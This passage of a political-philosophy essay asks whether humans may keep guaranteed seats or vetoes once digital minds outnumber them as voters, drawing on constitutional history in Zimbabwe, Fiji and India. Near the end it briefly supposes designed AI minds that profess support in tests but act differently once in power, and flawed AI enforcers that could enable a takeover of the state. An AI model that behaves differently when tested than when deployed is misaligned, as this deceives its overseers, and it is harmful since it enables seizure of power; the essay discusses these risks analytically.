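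### Influencing the voters instead

A digital party could try to influence the 10 million people who elect the members, rather than the members themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. In a two-candidate race that would end 52 per cent to 48, persuading slightly more than 2 per cent of voters to switch from the leader would change the winner.

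Some voters might leave their voting decisions entirely to AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), a book excerpt, describes personal AI systems that could learn people's preferences and vote on their behalf. It is broadly hopeful about the idea because such proxies could let people vote on far more questions. But it warns that a proxy might favour the views of the company that built it, and that people who stop debating politics may lose the ability to form their own views.

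Most of the rules for members would be oppressive if the state applied them to voters. A chamber can reasonably ask 100 legislators to record how they use AI, but a government that asked 10 million voters to do the same would be monitoring how they make up their minds. The secret ballot would also prevent it from comparing the AI's advice with their votes. The government could audit the companies that supply the advice, but people might still trust a biased adviser after a critical audit. If human voters knowingly elected members who had promised to obey an AI, a rule against such promises would override the choice of the people the chamber was meant to represent.

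## Whether extra weight for humans can be justified

Digital citizens could object to human seats even if every human member ignored AI advice and voted independently. Once the example polity has 990 million digital voters, 100 guaranteed seats give a human vote about fifty times the weight of a digital one. Suppose the digital voters are persons with as good a claim to political equality as any human. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that giving such a mind no say plausibly wrongs it, because a rational agent has a significant interest in helping to decide the arrangements that affect it. A fiftieth of a human's say is better than none, but humans would still have to justify the difference with reasons that a digital citizen could accept.

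### A minority that always loses

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that democracy has authority because people who disagree about justice can all see that it treats them as equals. He also argues that this authority is weakened when there is a persistent minority, a group that loses nearly every vote. The same argument could apply to humans if they became such a minority.

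1. A majority has full authority only while everyone can see that its decisions treat them as equals.
2. Equal votes usually achieve this, because people who lose on one issue can find new allies and win on another.
3. Humans would have no such chance if their main interests all hung together and set them apart from a united digital majority.
4. The majority's authority over humans would then be weaker, and extra weight for humans could restore it.

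A minority may rarely get its way even when the majority respects everyone's rights and votes on its honest view of justice. *The Limits of Democratic Authority* (Ten 2011) describes this situation, which Christiano calls the "pure" case. Christiano's clearest examples are indigenous groups in some countries. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh goes further and argues that majority rule itself conflicts with political equality, partly on the grounds that its defenders overlook the power that comes from numbers.

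In Ten's view, persistent minorities may not deserve special treatment. Their members vote on equal terms, and they may lose only because of how interests happen to cluster. Migrants, or prisoners serving excessive sentences, may suffer worse injustices from the same legislature. A digital citizen could similarly object to extra weight for humans by arguing that minds facing deletion suffer worse injustices.

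According to Ten, Christiano's remedy is to add a requirement that the results for every group stay above some minimum. A court might be able to enforce this for humans without giving them any extra seats. Ten suggests that an upper house with limited powers could help, mainly by bringing neglected views into debate rather than by vetoing bills, but he leaves open whether it would reduce injustice in practice.

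The argument also no longer applies if humans stop losing votes. If the digital majority split into rival parties, humans would have allies, as in the earlier voting examples. To test for this, a constitution could require a count of how often most human members of the first house were on the winning side over ten years.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Humans and digital minds may lose very different amounts when a vote goes against them. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They define stakes by how much the options affect a person's interests, understood as flourishing rather than money. Strong feelings about a decision don't by themselves give someone a stake in it. By this principle, if humans fall ill without clean water while digital minds only pay more for cooling, humans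 should have more power over water.

*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby 2020) gives an example with three voters and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one voter, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three fail by two to one. If votes are weighted by stakes, all three pass, and each voter gets the result that matters most to them.

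This reasoning supports a human veto on decisions about human necessities better than it supports reserving a third of the seats for humans. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would set weights separately for every pair of options, because a person can have a great deal at stake in one choice and nothing in another, and averaging the two would misrepresent both. A fixed 100 seats gives humans the same medium weight in every decision. That is too little to stop a united majority from taking their water, and more than they need when the legislature decides who owns an edited copy of a mind. For general elections, Brighouse and Fleurbaey assume roughly equal stakes and accept equal votes.

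Someone would have to measure the stakes, and the results wouldn't always favour humans. Digital minds might have far more at stake in a bill on electricity or deletion. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also let the measure give priority to people who are badly off. If humans lived comfortably while millions of digital minds couldn't pay for the hardware that kept them running, that priority would shift power towards the digital minds.

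Copying creates a more basic difficulty, because every new mind adds its own stake to the total. If 10 million humans opposed 990 million digital voters in a vote on water weighted by stakes, the humans would win only if each had more than 99 times as much at stake as each digital voter. If the digital population grew to 9.9 billion, each human would need more than 990 times as much at stake. Weighting by stakes would therefore delay the swamping of human voters but not prevent it.

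Justifying a lasting veto requires a different way of comparing interests. Ten explains that Christiano defends liberal rights by comparing people one pair at a time, so that many small interests can't add up to outweigh one person's vital interest. If the same method applied to water, a human's need to drink would outweigh digital minds' wish for cheaper cooling, however many digital minds there were. The method would not settle a case in which some digital minds would also die without the water.

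Angell and Huseby reject a proposal by Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that would give everyone the same total number of votes and let them concentrate those votes on the decisions that mattered most to them. Suppose the country made 100 decisions a year and gave everyone 100 votes to distribute. If every human put all 100 on water, they would cast 1 billion votes, just beating the 990 million cast by digital voters who spread theirs evenly. But if each digital voter moved one extra vote to water, humans would lose by almost two to one.

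### Having members in the room

Another defence of guaranteed seats is that legislators overlook problems they have never faced. Iris Marion Young, Anne Phillips and Will Kymlicka developed this defence in the 1990s for groups such as women, ethnic minorities and indigenous peoples. They argued that people in different social positions learn different things from experience, and that a fair decision has to take into account the problems legislators would otherwise overlook, so some members of each disadvantaged group should be present.

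In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young also proposed a veto for oppressed groups over policies that affect them directly, such as land use for Native American reservations. Phillips's *The Politics of Presence* (1995) emphasises that members with direct experience may be the first to raise problems that no party has yet put in its programme. Digital legislators might have a detailed policy on hospitals and still not notice that their new appointment system makes no allowance for patients' need to sleep.

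Critics reply that reserved seats treat a group as if it had one interest. A human landlord and a human tenant may disagree about rent far more than either disagrees with a digital mind, so a human member elected by landlords can't speak for both. Young later answered, in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), that members of a group share a perspective, a starting point for seeing problems, rather than a set of interests or opinions. This is a good argument for having some human members, but it makes a general human veto harder to defend, because people with the same perspective may want opposite laws.

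Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that an artificial person trained on a vast amount of human writing could reason about the human standpoint much better than humans could reason about its own. If so, the argument that a group needs its own members in the legislature would be stronger for digital members in a human legislature than for human members in a digital one. But reading about hunger is different from depending on food, and digital legislators couldn't learn from old texts what humans needed this year.

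Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) distinguishes two grounds for guaranteed seats. Seats that compensate for disadvantage should end when the disadvantage does. Seats that protect a people's right to govern itself can be permanent, but they matter chiefly on bodies that can change that right. Humans could claim seats on the second ground if they ran their own towns or health services. They might then have a weaker claim to vote on digital affairs, since the digital majority would have given up its say over human affairs.

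### A cheap promise to the people already here

Shulman and Bostrom offer a more pragmatic argument. Some digital minds might be "super-beneficiaries", which gain far more well-being than humans can from the same resources. A utilitarian who cared only about total well-being might give them everything. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: all resources to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans.

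The third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second to a utilitarian. Shulman and Bostrom think it may be over 90 per cent as good as the first from an ordinary human viewpoint, because digital minds could make the world enormously richer. If the economy were 10,000 times its present size, 0.01 per cent of it would equal everything people produce today. Because nobody can be sure which moral theory is right, a policy that does very well on both views is safer than one that would be disastrous if its supporters were wrong.

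The argument depends on that wealth. Humans would starve on 0.01 per cent of today's economy, and even on a much larger share. In a country where digital minds were dying for lack of electricity, protecting humans might be expensive, and a digital majority could reasonably ask for different terms.

Shulman and Bostrom's argument is also about resources, whereas seats confer power over other people. They compare protecting humans with society's support for elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family, but that support does not include reserving a third of the seats in Parliament for them. Humans could answer that a promise of income is worth little without some power to enforce it, as the hereditary peers discovered with their own bargains. That supports a human veto over changes to the income and to the veto itself. A veto over all legislation could deprive the digital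 majority of far more than 0.01 per cent of what it values.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. This would make it more stable, but it raises another moral problem. They ask how people would react to a proposal to set human children's political attitudes by genetic engineering. Bradley and Saad find it dubious to engineer a mind to consent to treatment that would ordinarily harm it severely and that mainly benefits others. A smaller vote is a milder burden than that, but if voters were designed to approve of the arrangement, their approval would be poor evidence that it was fair.

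### The comparison with race and birth

Past elites also had reasons for giving themselves extra political weight. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. Bradley and Saad observe that many atrocities came from harming outsiders to benefit insiders, and they recommend being sceptical whenever someone defends such harm as serving a greater good.

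One reply is that communities may put their own members first, as states do when they give citizens more generous welfare than they give foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this wouldn't exclude digital minds who had become part of the community. A human may have closer ties to a digital colleague or assistant than to a human stranger on the other side of the world.

A better reply separates a person's worth from the protection that person needs. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that ranking persons by how sentient they are would in effect create a caste system. They follow Rawls, who compared having the capacities of a citizen to being inside a circle, where a point near the edge is as much inside as one at the centre. Giving humans extra seats on the grounds that they are worth more would violate that equality, but giving them a veto over food policy because they need to eat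 would not necessarily do so. A ramp for wheelchair users, similarly, doesn't rank them above people who can walk.

Still, a minority can describe almost any privilege as protection, as Calhoun did for slaveholders. Humans would have controlled the country before enfranchising digital minds, and might still own most of its land and computers. A human veto on taxing data centres would mainly protect their owners, and the comparison with past elites would then be fair. A useful test from Shulman and Bostrom is whether people would accept the same rule for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. Most people would probably let a small human minority block a law that cut off its food, but not every law it disliked.

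### If the problem is copying

Defenders of human seats might say that they object to rapid copying rather than to digital minds as such. Shulman and Bostrom's case for vote-sharing supports part of this reply, because a limit on copied voters would apply equally to humans who could duplicate themselves and would cover a company that grew human voters on demand.

But the same reply counts against a permanent human-only chamber. The chamber would exclude even a digital citizen who has lived in the country for forty years and never copied herself, and so has done nothing to swamp other voters. Even if limits on copying worked, humans might become a minority over several centuries, as many groups have through ordinary population change. Copying would then no longer justify giving humans extra weight.

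A chamber designed consistently around the concern about mass copying would admit anyone from a slow-growing population, human or digital. Suppose 5 million of the 990 million digital voters had no copies and came from such populations. Together with the 10 million humans, they would make up a third of the chamber's voters. The chamber would protect both groups against mass copying, but it could still vote to cut the human stipend if some humans agreed. Humans who rejected this design would have to defend a human-only chamber on other grounds, such as their physical needs.

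The ability to copy digital minds could justify a human-only chamber for a limited time. If officials couldn't yet tell copied voters from others, reserving some seats for humans might be the only workable safeguard. That justification would end once officials could tell them apart.

### Minorities among digital minds

Any argument that protects humans because they are few and vulnerable should also protect digital minds in the same position. Shulman and Bostrom expect that competition could push wages below what humans need to live, and they say obsolete digital minds might not survive on those wages either. Suppose 2 million digital minds can run only on an old type of computer, and the other 988 million want to scrap those computers to save electricity. The 2 million would lose every vote on the subject, even though their lives would be at stake and keeping the computers might cost the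 majority very little.

Digital minds would have at least as strong a claim to a veto over scrapping their computers as humans have to one over laws on food. Giving only humans a veto would suggest that it was really based on species. A general rule could instead let any group challenge a law that threatened its members' survival.

Such a rule would need to guard against minorities created to exploit it. A company could create a million minds with an unusual need and use their veto to block a competitor's power station. A court might require the group to have existed for some years before the dispute and to have no other way to meet its need. The 2 million minds could reasonably refuse to be edited to run on newer machines if the edit changed their memories or characters.

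### How much each argument would allow

The table shows what each argument could support in the example polity. The figure of 40 seats is based on 20 committees with two human members each.

| Argument | How much power | Over which subjects | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent minorities | Enough to keep results above a minimum, or a court that can do so | Those on which humans keep losing | While humans rarely win |
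| Stakes | A veto, if vital needs outweigh any number of small interests | Food, water, medicine and similar needs | While humans have those needs |
| Group representation | About 40 seats, without a general veto | All subjects in debate | Until the disadvantage ends, or permanently to protect self-government |
| Compromise | A veto over changes to the promised share | Human income and the veto itself | As long as the promise lasts and remains cheap |
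| Rapid copying | Shared votes for copies, with human seats only as a stopgap | Elections | Until officials can enforce limits on copying |

None of these arguments clearly justifies giving humans a third of the votes on every subject forever. A fixed third also becomes harder to defend as the digital population grows, because each human's vote counts for more relative to each digital mind's, even though humans need no more food than before. A veto over necessities avoids this problem because its scope depends on what humans need, not on how many digital voters there are.

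The arguments about stakes and compromise both support such a veto, and the first argument would too if courts failed to keep humans above the minimum. The veto could be combined with seats that let humans take part in debate. Neither the veto nor the seats should expire automatically, because humans might be losing more often by then. A regular review could assess whether humans still had the needs that justified the veto and whether the first house still neglected them. Both groups would have to take part, since humans would have an interest in answering yes and the digital majority in answering no.

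## How guaranteed seats are abolished, and what can protect them

A digital majority could try to abolish the human seats without waiting for a review to find them unnecessary. The table lists nine ways to remove a safeguard, with an example of each and the defence that seems most useful against it.

| Route | Example | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the safeguard directly | Zimbabwe's white seats, 1987 | Require the protected group's consent |
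| Repeal the lock first, then the safeguard | The two-step route left open by Britain's Parliament Act | Make the lock cover itself |
| Redefine the group | A law that counts AI trained on human writing as human | Put the definition under the same lock |
| Pack the chamber | The threat to create new peers in 1911 | Fix the number of members |
| Govern around the chamber | India's use of a money bill for Aadhaar | Define the veto by what a measure does |
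| Let the safeguard expire | India's Anglo-Indian seats, 2020 | Make it continue by default |
| Write a new constitution | Fiji, 2013 | Little in law |
| Persuade a court to reinterpret the text | Fiji, 2025 | Give the group a say in choosing judges |
| Use force | Fiji's coups | Share control of the army and police |

Entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law, can block the first few routes to abolition but does much less against the last three.

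### Zimbabwe's seven-year lock

When white-ruled Rhodesia became independent as Zimbabwe in 1980, whites were roughly 3 per cent of the population. The settlement that ended the guerrilla war, set out in *Southern Rhodesia Constitutional Conference Held at Lancaster House* (1979), gave them 20 of the 100 seats in the House of Assembly. White, Asian and mixed-race voters elected the 20 members on a separate roll. For seven years, only a unanimous vote of the House could change this arrangement, so any one member could block an amendment. After that, an amendment needed 70 votes. The Senate could delay an amendment for 180 days but not stop it.

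A government minister announced plans to renegotiate the white seats as the first members took their oaths, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Zimbabwe swears in its parliamentarians* (1980). In 1985 white voters gave 15 of the 20 seats to the party of Ian Smith, who had led the old white government. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reported that Prime Minister Robert Mugabe then vowed to scrap the seats immediately. They lasted another two years, most likely because of the unanimity rule.

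In August 1987, soon after the rule expired, the House voted to abolish the seats with at least 70 votes in favour and none against. The Christian Science Monitor's *Zimbabwe whites lose special political status* credits four white independents with bringing the total to 70. Smith's party accepted the reform but abstained because it disliked the plan for filling the vacancies.

Blocking the amendment would have taken 31 votes, and the white members had 20. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Zimbabwe Moves to Limit Whites’ Role*, Mugabe's party held 67 seats and the main black opposition party held 13, so the white parties could have blocked the amendment with the opposition party's help. But that party had little reason to defend racial seats, and many white voters considered them an anachronism.

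Under Zimbabwe's plan to abolish the seats reserved for whites, the other 80 members would choose 20 replacements to serve until the next election. Critics claimed before the vote that some white independents would support abolition on the understanding that they would get these places, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Zimbabwe ready to end reserved seats for whites*. A digital majority could tempt human members in the same way. A constitution could reduce the temptation by barring anyone who votes to abolish the human seats from any office the majority fills afterwards.

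### Fiji's four constitutions

Fiji's two main communities are indigenous Fijians and Indo-Fijians, most of whom descend from Indian labourers on colonial sugar plantations. According to ACE Project's *Fiji*, they made up 51 and 43 per cent of the population in the 1996 census. For decades they elected many of their legislators to communal seats, and only one community could vote for each seat.

| Constitution | Seats in the lower house | How the arrangement ended |
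|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 22 Fijian, 22 Indo-Fijian, 8 for others | Two military coups in 1987 |
| 1990 | 37 Fijian, 33 for others | Parliament replaced it after a review |
| 1997 | 46 communal, 25 open to all | The military government abolished it in 2009 |
| 2013 | No communal seats | Still in force, with weaker locks since 2025 |

Fiji's 1970 constitution required supermajorities for amendments, but after a government with mainly Indo-Fijian support won the 1987 election, the army officer Sitiveni Rabuka overthrew the constitution without a vote. The 1990 constitution then guaranteed indigenous Fijians a majority of seats. Indo-Fijian members gained leverage only when that majority split. According to ConstitutionNet, Rabuka needed the support of a mainly Indo-Fijian party to become prime minister in 1992, and such parties made him agree to a speedy constitutional review.

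The resulting 1997 constitution gave each community a veto over changes to its own seats, according to Devpolicy Blog's *The sad death of Fiji’s 1997 Constitution* (2025). This was stronger protection than Zimbabwe's later 70-vote rule, but the military removed it without a vote. Its commander, Frank Bainimarama, declared the constitution abolished during a coup in 2000, and the Court of Appeal restored it the next year. He seized power again in 2006, and when the court ruled his government illegal in 2009, the regime abolished the constitution the following day. Court rulings could protect the communal seats only while the military was willing to obey them.

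Bainimarama's government imposed Fiji's 2013 constitution, which ended communal seats. Amending it required the support of three-quarters of parliament and three-quarters of all registered voters. Some people defended these thresholds because they gave Indo-Fijians a veto without naming the group. In March 2025 an amendment bill fell two votes short of the 42 it needed in parliament. fijivillage's *Cabinet seeks Supreme Court opinion on constitutional amendment process* reports that the bill won 40 votes to 14, with one member not voting.

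That August the Supreme Court lowered the requirement for amending the constitution to two-thirds of parliament, or 37 members, and a majority of those voting in a referendum. FBC News' *Constitutional changes now require two-thirds of Parliament* (2025) reports that the chief justice, Salesi Temo, objected that the constitution had been imposed on Fijians. The court also found that the old thresholds made amendment nearly impossible.

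Digital citizens could make both complaints about a constitution that humans wrote before any digital mind could vote. Asking them to ratify the human seats soon after they got the vote would answer the first complaint but would also let them reject the seats.

### India's Anglo-Indian seats

India removed a safeguard for Anglo-Indians by leaving it out of a renewal. Its constitution defines Anglo-Indians by European descent in the male line. Journals of India explains that the president could nominate up to two of them to the lower house, the Lok Sabha, if the community seemed underrepresented there. Like the seats for the scheduled castes and tribes, this power had an expiry date, which Parliament had repeatedly extended.

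Before the next expiry, on 25 January 2020, the government proposed renewing only the caste and tribal seats, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Constitution (One Hundred and Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Bill, 2019*. The Lok Sabha passed the bill by 352 votes to none, according to The Quint's *LS Passes Bill to Extend SC/ST Quota; Anglo-Indians Excluded*. Opposition members criticised the omission of the Anglo-Indian seats, but voting against the bill would have meant opposing the much larger caste and tribal quotas. The law minister said the census had found only 296 Anglo-Indians, a figure opposition members questioned, according to The Wire. He also said the government might reconsider the nominations later, according to The Pioneer.

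India's special majority for constitutional amendments normally protects existing arrangements. But because the Anglo-Indian seats had an expiry date, their supporters needed a special majority to keep them, while the government could end them by doing nothing. The community could petition and protest, but it had no elected members of its own and no veto.

Humans could make this kind of omission harder by putting their guarantee in the same clause as protections that digital minds want, with a rule that the clause must be kept or dropped as a whole.

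### The arithmetic of repeal

Suppose all the digital members of the 300-seat assembly want to repeal the human seats. The table shows how many human votes they would need if humans hold 100 seats and if humans hold 60, the same share of seats as whites had in Zimbabwe.

| Rule for repeal | Human votes needed, 100 human seats | Human votes needed, 60 human seats |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all members (200) | 0 | 0 |
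| 70 per cent (210) | 10 | 0 |
| Three-quarters (225) | 25 | 0 |
| Two-thirds, plus a majority of human members | 51 | 31 |
| Unanimity | 100 | 60 |

Only the last two rules protect humans who hold a fifth of the seats. Even with 100 seats, humans would lose the protection of the three-quarters rule if the majority could enlarge the assembly to 400 seats by ordinary law. Requiring the consent of most human members prevents this, because adding digital seats doesn't change the number of human votes needed.

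Whether a supermajority requirement blocks an amendment depends heavily on how many seats each party holds. In June 2026 Zimbabwe's National Assembly voted 216 to 42 for an amendment to extend the terms of the president and parliament, well above the 187 votes required, according to The African Mirror. Two months earlier, an Indian amendment on redrawing constituencies won a majority of 298 to 230 but failed because it was 54 votes short of two-thirds, according to Deccan Herald's *Constitution amendment bill on delimitation, linked to women's quota, fails to pass* (2026).

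### Can a lock protect itself?

A consent requirement gives little protection if the majority can repeal it first. Article V of the US Constitution raises the best-known version of this problem. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and ratification by three-quarters of the states, but Article V adds that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Gouverneur Morris proposed this guarantee two days before the 1787 convention ended, after small states voiced concern, and no delegate opposed it.

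Lawyers disagree about whether the other states could take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent by first amending Article V to delete the guarantee and then changing the Senate. On a literal reading they could, because Article V protects the states' equal votes but doesn't expressly protect the sentence that guarantees them. Others argue that this would make the guarantee meaningless, and that deleting it without a state's consent would already break the promise on which small states joined the union.

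An amendment could also leave every state two senators, and so an equal vote, but take away the Senate's powers. No court has settled whether any of this would be lawful. The question may never arise, because any 13 states can block an amendment, and the 13 smallest have only about 4 per cent of the population.

The drafters of a human guarantee could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring human consent for any change to the number of human seats, their powers, the definition of a human or the consent rule itself. The rule would also have to cover replacement of the whole constitution, although supporters of a new constitution might deny that the old one bound them.

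### Unamendable clauses and foreign guarantors

Some constitutions forbid certain amendments altogether. Germany's, for instance, protects human dignity and the division of the country into states. A similar clause for guaranteed human seats would stop human members from being bribed or frightened into consenting to repeal. But it would also prevent humans from giving up the seats for something better, and it would leave the majority no lawful way to change the guarantee.

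The British MP Michael English raised a similar objection in 1982, when Parliament debated a Canadian constitution that required every province's agreement to some amendments. *Constitution Act, 1982 Enacted* (UK House of Commons, 1982) records his warning that a province with 1 or 2 per cent of the population could hold out against everyone else, and that Canadians would then have to act illegally or ask the British Parliament for help. Canada has had no such rupture, though several attempts at major reform have failed. Humans could hold out in the same way as the small province, but a digital majority would have no outside parliament to ask for help.

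*Supreme Court advises 2013 Constitution can be amended* (Narayan, 2025) reports that Fiji's lower thresholds for constitutional amendment do not apply to the section granting immunity from prosecution to people involved in the coups. The chief justice left that section's absolute bar on amendment in place for the sake of stability. A clause may last longer when the people it protects could cause serious trouble if it were removed.

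A treaty gives another state a reason to object. Austria's 1946 agreement with Italy on the German-speaking minority in South Tyrol allowed it to take the dispute to the United Nations, and Italy later granted the region wide autonomy. Britain called China's 2020 security law a breach of their treaty on Hong Kong but had no practical way to enforce the treaty. Guarantors can also take sides, as Greece and Turkey did in Cyprus. For humans, the most useful guarantor would be a country that supplied something the digital majority needed, such as computer chips, and whose own government was unlikely to come under digital control.

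### Parchment barriers

James Madison doubted that written limits could restrain a determined majority. In a 1788 letter to Thomas Jefferson, he wrote that "overbearing majorities" in every American state had repeatedly violated these "parchment barriers". In *The Federalist* he argued that officeholders needed both the means and a personal motive to resist encroachment. A human chamber with a veto would have the means, and its members would have the motive if their own voters could punish them for giving way.

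In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast explains when rulers have reason to obey the rules. In his model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of at least one. The ruler can take from one group and share the gains with the other. Citizens lose something by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups join in, so the ruler gets away with it unless the favoured group defends the victims. A constitution helps by defining violations in advance, so that both groups recognise one and expect each other to act.

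Suppose a ruling digital bloc offers a smaller digital bloc $2 billion to accept the abolition of the human seats, and resisting would cost the smaller bloc $1 billion. In the short run, the smaller bloc is $3 billion better off accepting than resisting. But the ruling bloc might later use the precedent to take $50 billion from it. Suppose resisting now would prevent that. If the chance of the later loss is 10 per cent, the expected loss from accepting is $5 billion, so the smaller bloc should resist. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected loss is $2.5 billion, so it should accept.

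Humans would be safer if the rule protecting them also protected digital minorities. A clear rule, such as a guarantee of 100 seats, would also help more than a promise of "fair representation", because different groups could see at once that someone had broken it. Neither measure would help against a single united bloc of copies, since there would be no second digital group to persuade to defend the rule.

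The history of constitutions gives little reason to expect guaranteed seats to be permanent. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that the median national constitution since 1789 lasted about 19 years. If the yearly risk of replacement were constant and consistent with that median, the constitution in force when a person was 20 would have about a one in nine chance of still being in force when they were 80. The figure includes many dictatorships and unstable new states, so a rich democracy's constitution might last much longer. A new constitution can also keep old guarantees.

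Elkins and his colleagues found that constitutions tend to last longer when more groups take part in making them, and when they are more detailed and reasonably easy to amend. This favours making a few protections for humans very hard to change over making the entire constitution almost impossible to change.

Fast digital minds could make guaranteed seats even less secure. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property came at their usual intervals, but on digital rather than human timescales, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. If constitutional change happened ten times faster, the median constitution would last less than two years.

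### What leverage humans would keep

Before digital minds could vote, humans would be at their strongest, because they would control both the army and the terms of citizenship. Afterwards, they might keep some economic power by owning land, power stations and computer hardware. But ownership depends on courts and police, which a digital majority could eventually control. Work would give humans even less leverage if competition pushed wages below what they need to live, which Shulman and Bostrom think might happen. Whites in Zimbabwe lost their guaranteed seats in 1987 even though they were still a major force in the economy.

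Control of electricity might be more effective, since digital minds cannot run without it. A human veto over grid management would give the majority a reason to negotiate. Threatening to shut the grid down would be far more dangerous, because a shutdown would stop 990 million minds, some perhaps permanently, and the threat would make the majority more likely to take control by force.

Humans' most promising leverage may come from the rapid replacement of digital minds. A mind in this year's dominant edition could be in an obsolete minority five years later, and it would then want a strong precedent against stripping outnumbered groups of their protections. Older digital minds could be natural allies for humans if they lived long enough to vote and did not expect newer editions to share their interests.

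### AI systems that enforce the agreement

Bostrom and Shulman suggest building AI systems to enforce constitutions and treaties. Exact copying could keep the enforcers' commitments the same for generations, whereas human judges retire and their successors may think differently. For many purposes the enforcers would need at least human-level intelligence, because they would have to recognise violations nobody had foreseen.

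Two parties that distrust each other could build such a system together and make its workings transparent to both. Bostrom and Shulman point out that this fails if one side hides vulnerabilities that the other can't detect. Alternatively, the less capable side could design the system and the more capable side could inspect it. Humans would probably be the less capable side, so this method would suit them better, but only if they could design a good enough system. They might have to do so early, before digital minds became much more capable than humans.

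The system would also need some power of its own. If it could only announce that a law was invalid, a hostile government could ignore it, as Fiji's regime ignored the Court of Appeal. A system that controlled the police or human stipend payments could do more, but a hidden flaw in it might then let an attacker take over the state. Copies would share the flaw, so one successful attack could disable them all. Bostrom and Shulman say that several groups in society should jointly supervise any autonomous security force, which would give digital citizens some control over the enforcers.

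Bostrom and Shulman note that the same enforcers could uphold either minority rights or tyrannical rule. Humans who built them before sharing power could use them to protect their food supply, but also to make a monopoly on land permanent.

An enforcer with human-level intelligence might have moral claims too. Bostrom and Shulman argue that an AI capable of informed consent should not be made to work without that consent. If the enforcer could refuse or resign, the guarantee would depend on its continued consent. Designing it never to want to do either would raise the same moral problem as designing voters to support human protections.

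### Voters designed to support human seats

Shulman and Bostrom propose a supportive supermajority of digital minds that would uphold human protections even when designing its successors. Guaranteed seats would let humans manage with less support. In a legislature with 100 human and 200 digital members, the humans would need only 50 digital members to vote with them to block a repeal of their seats, even if a simple majority could pass it.

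Keeping that support could be harder than creating it. Suppose 72 million of the first 90 million digital voters favour the human seats and 18 million oppose them. If supporters double every two years and opponents double every year, the groups will be equal after four years. After eight years, supporters will be a fifth of digital voters and elect only 40 of the 200 digital members, 10 fewer than humans need. Minds that spend nothing on protecting humans might well multiply faster, so the proposal would probably also require limits on reproduction.

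The designers could also fail to create minds that support human protections. A mind might express support during tests and act differently once it had power, or somebody might later reprogram it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved versions of a mind could approve or veto changes to it, which might catch some tampering. This would not help if the original had never really supported the protections.

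Shulman and Bostrom offer two replies to the worry that humans would be manufacturing consent to their own privileges. The first is that programmers may have no neutral default, since they must give a digital mind some preferences. The second is that a digital mind might hold the designed preference without the guilt or inner conflict that a human child engineered to please its parents might suffer.

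The first reply shows that makers can't avoid choosing a mind's preferences, but not that they may choose ones that serve themselves. The second reduces the harm to the mind but doesn't make its vote better evidence that the arrangement is fair. Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn that engineered consent can't reliably protect an AI's interests. A mild disposition to keep agreements with anyone, human or digital, would be easier to defend than a specific loyalty to 100 human seats. It would also leave these minds free to argue for changing the seats by lawful means.

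### Permanent seats or a date

Jefferson argued in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because one generation had no right to bind the next. Madison replied that regular expiry would create uncertainty and weaken respect for government. Digital citizens who had no part in the original settlement could repeat Jefferson's argument, and humans who depended on that settlement for food could answer with Madison's.

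Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially changes that remove the will to reverse them. Designed loyalty and incorruptible enforcers could have that effect. A date for reconsideration might also make a majority more patient. Mugabe's government complied with a restriction it disliked when only two years of it remained, although nobody can know whether it would have obeyed a permanent one.

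But what happens on the review date matters as much as when it falls. If the human seats expired unless two-thirds of the assembly voted to renew them, the 100 human members would need 100 digital votes to keep them, just as the Anglo-Indian seats depended on the votes of others. If the seats continued unless three-quarters voted to end them, the digital majority would need 25 human votes to abolish them. Continuing the seats by default would protect humans far better, even if both rules required a debate on the same day.

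A constitution could also relax its protections in stages. For the first fifty years, repealing them might require the consent of a majority of human members, and after that only three-quarters of the whole assembly. This would give digital citizens a lawful prospect of change, though fifty years could feel like five thousand to minds that ran a hundred times as fast as human brains. A human born on the day of the settlement would be fifty when the rule relaxed and might depend on the stipend for another forty years, so the stricter rule would need to last longer for the stipend than for the seats.
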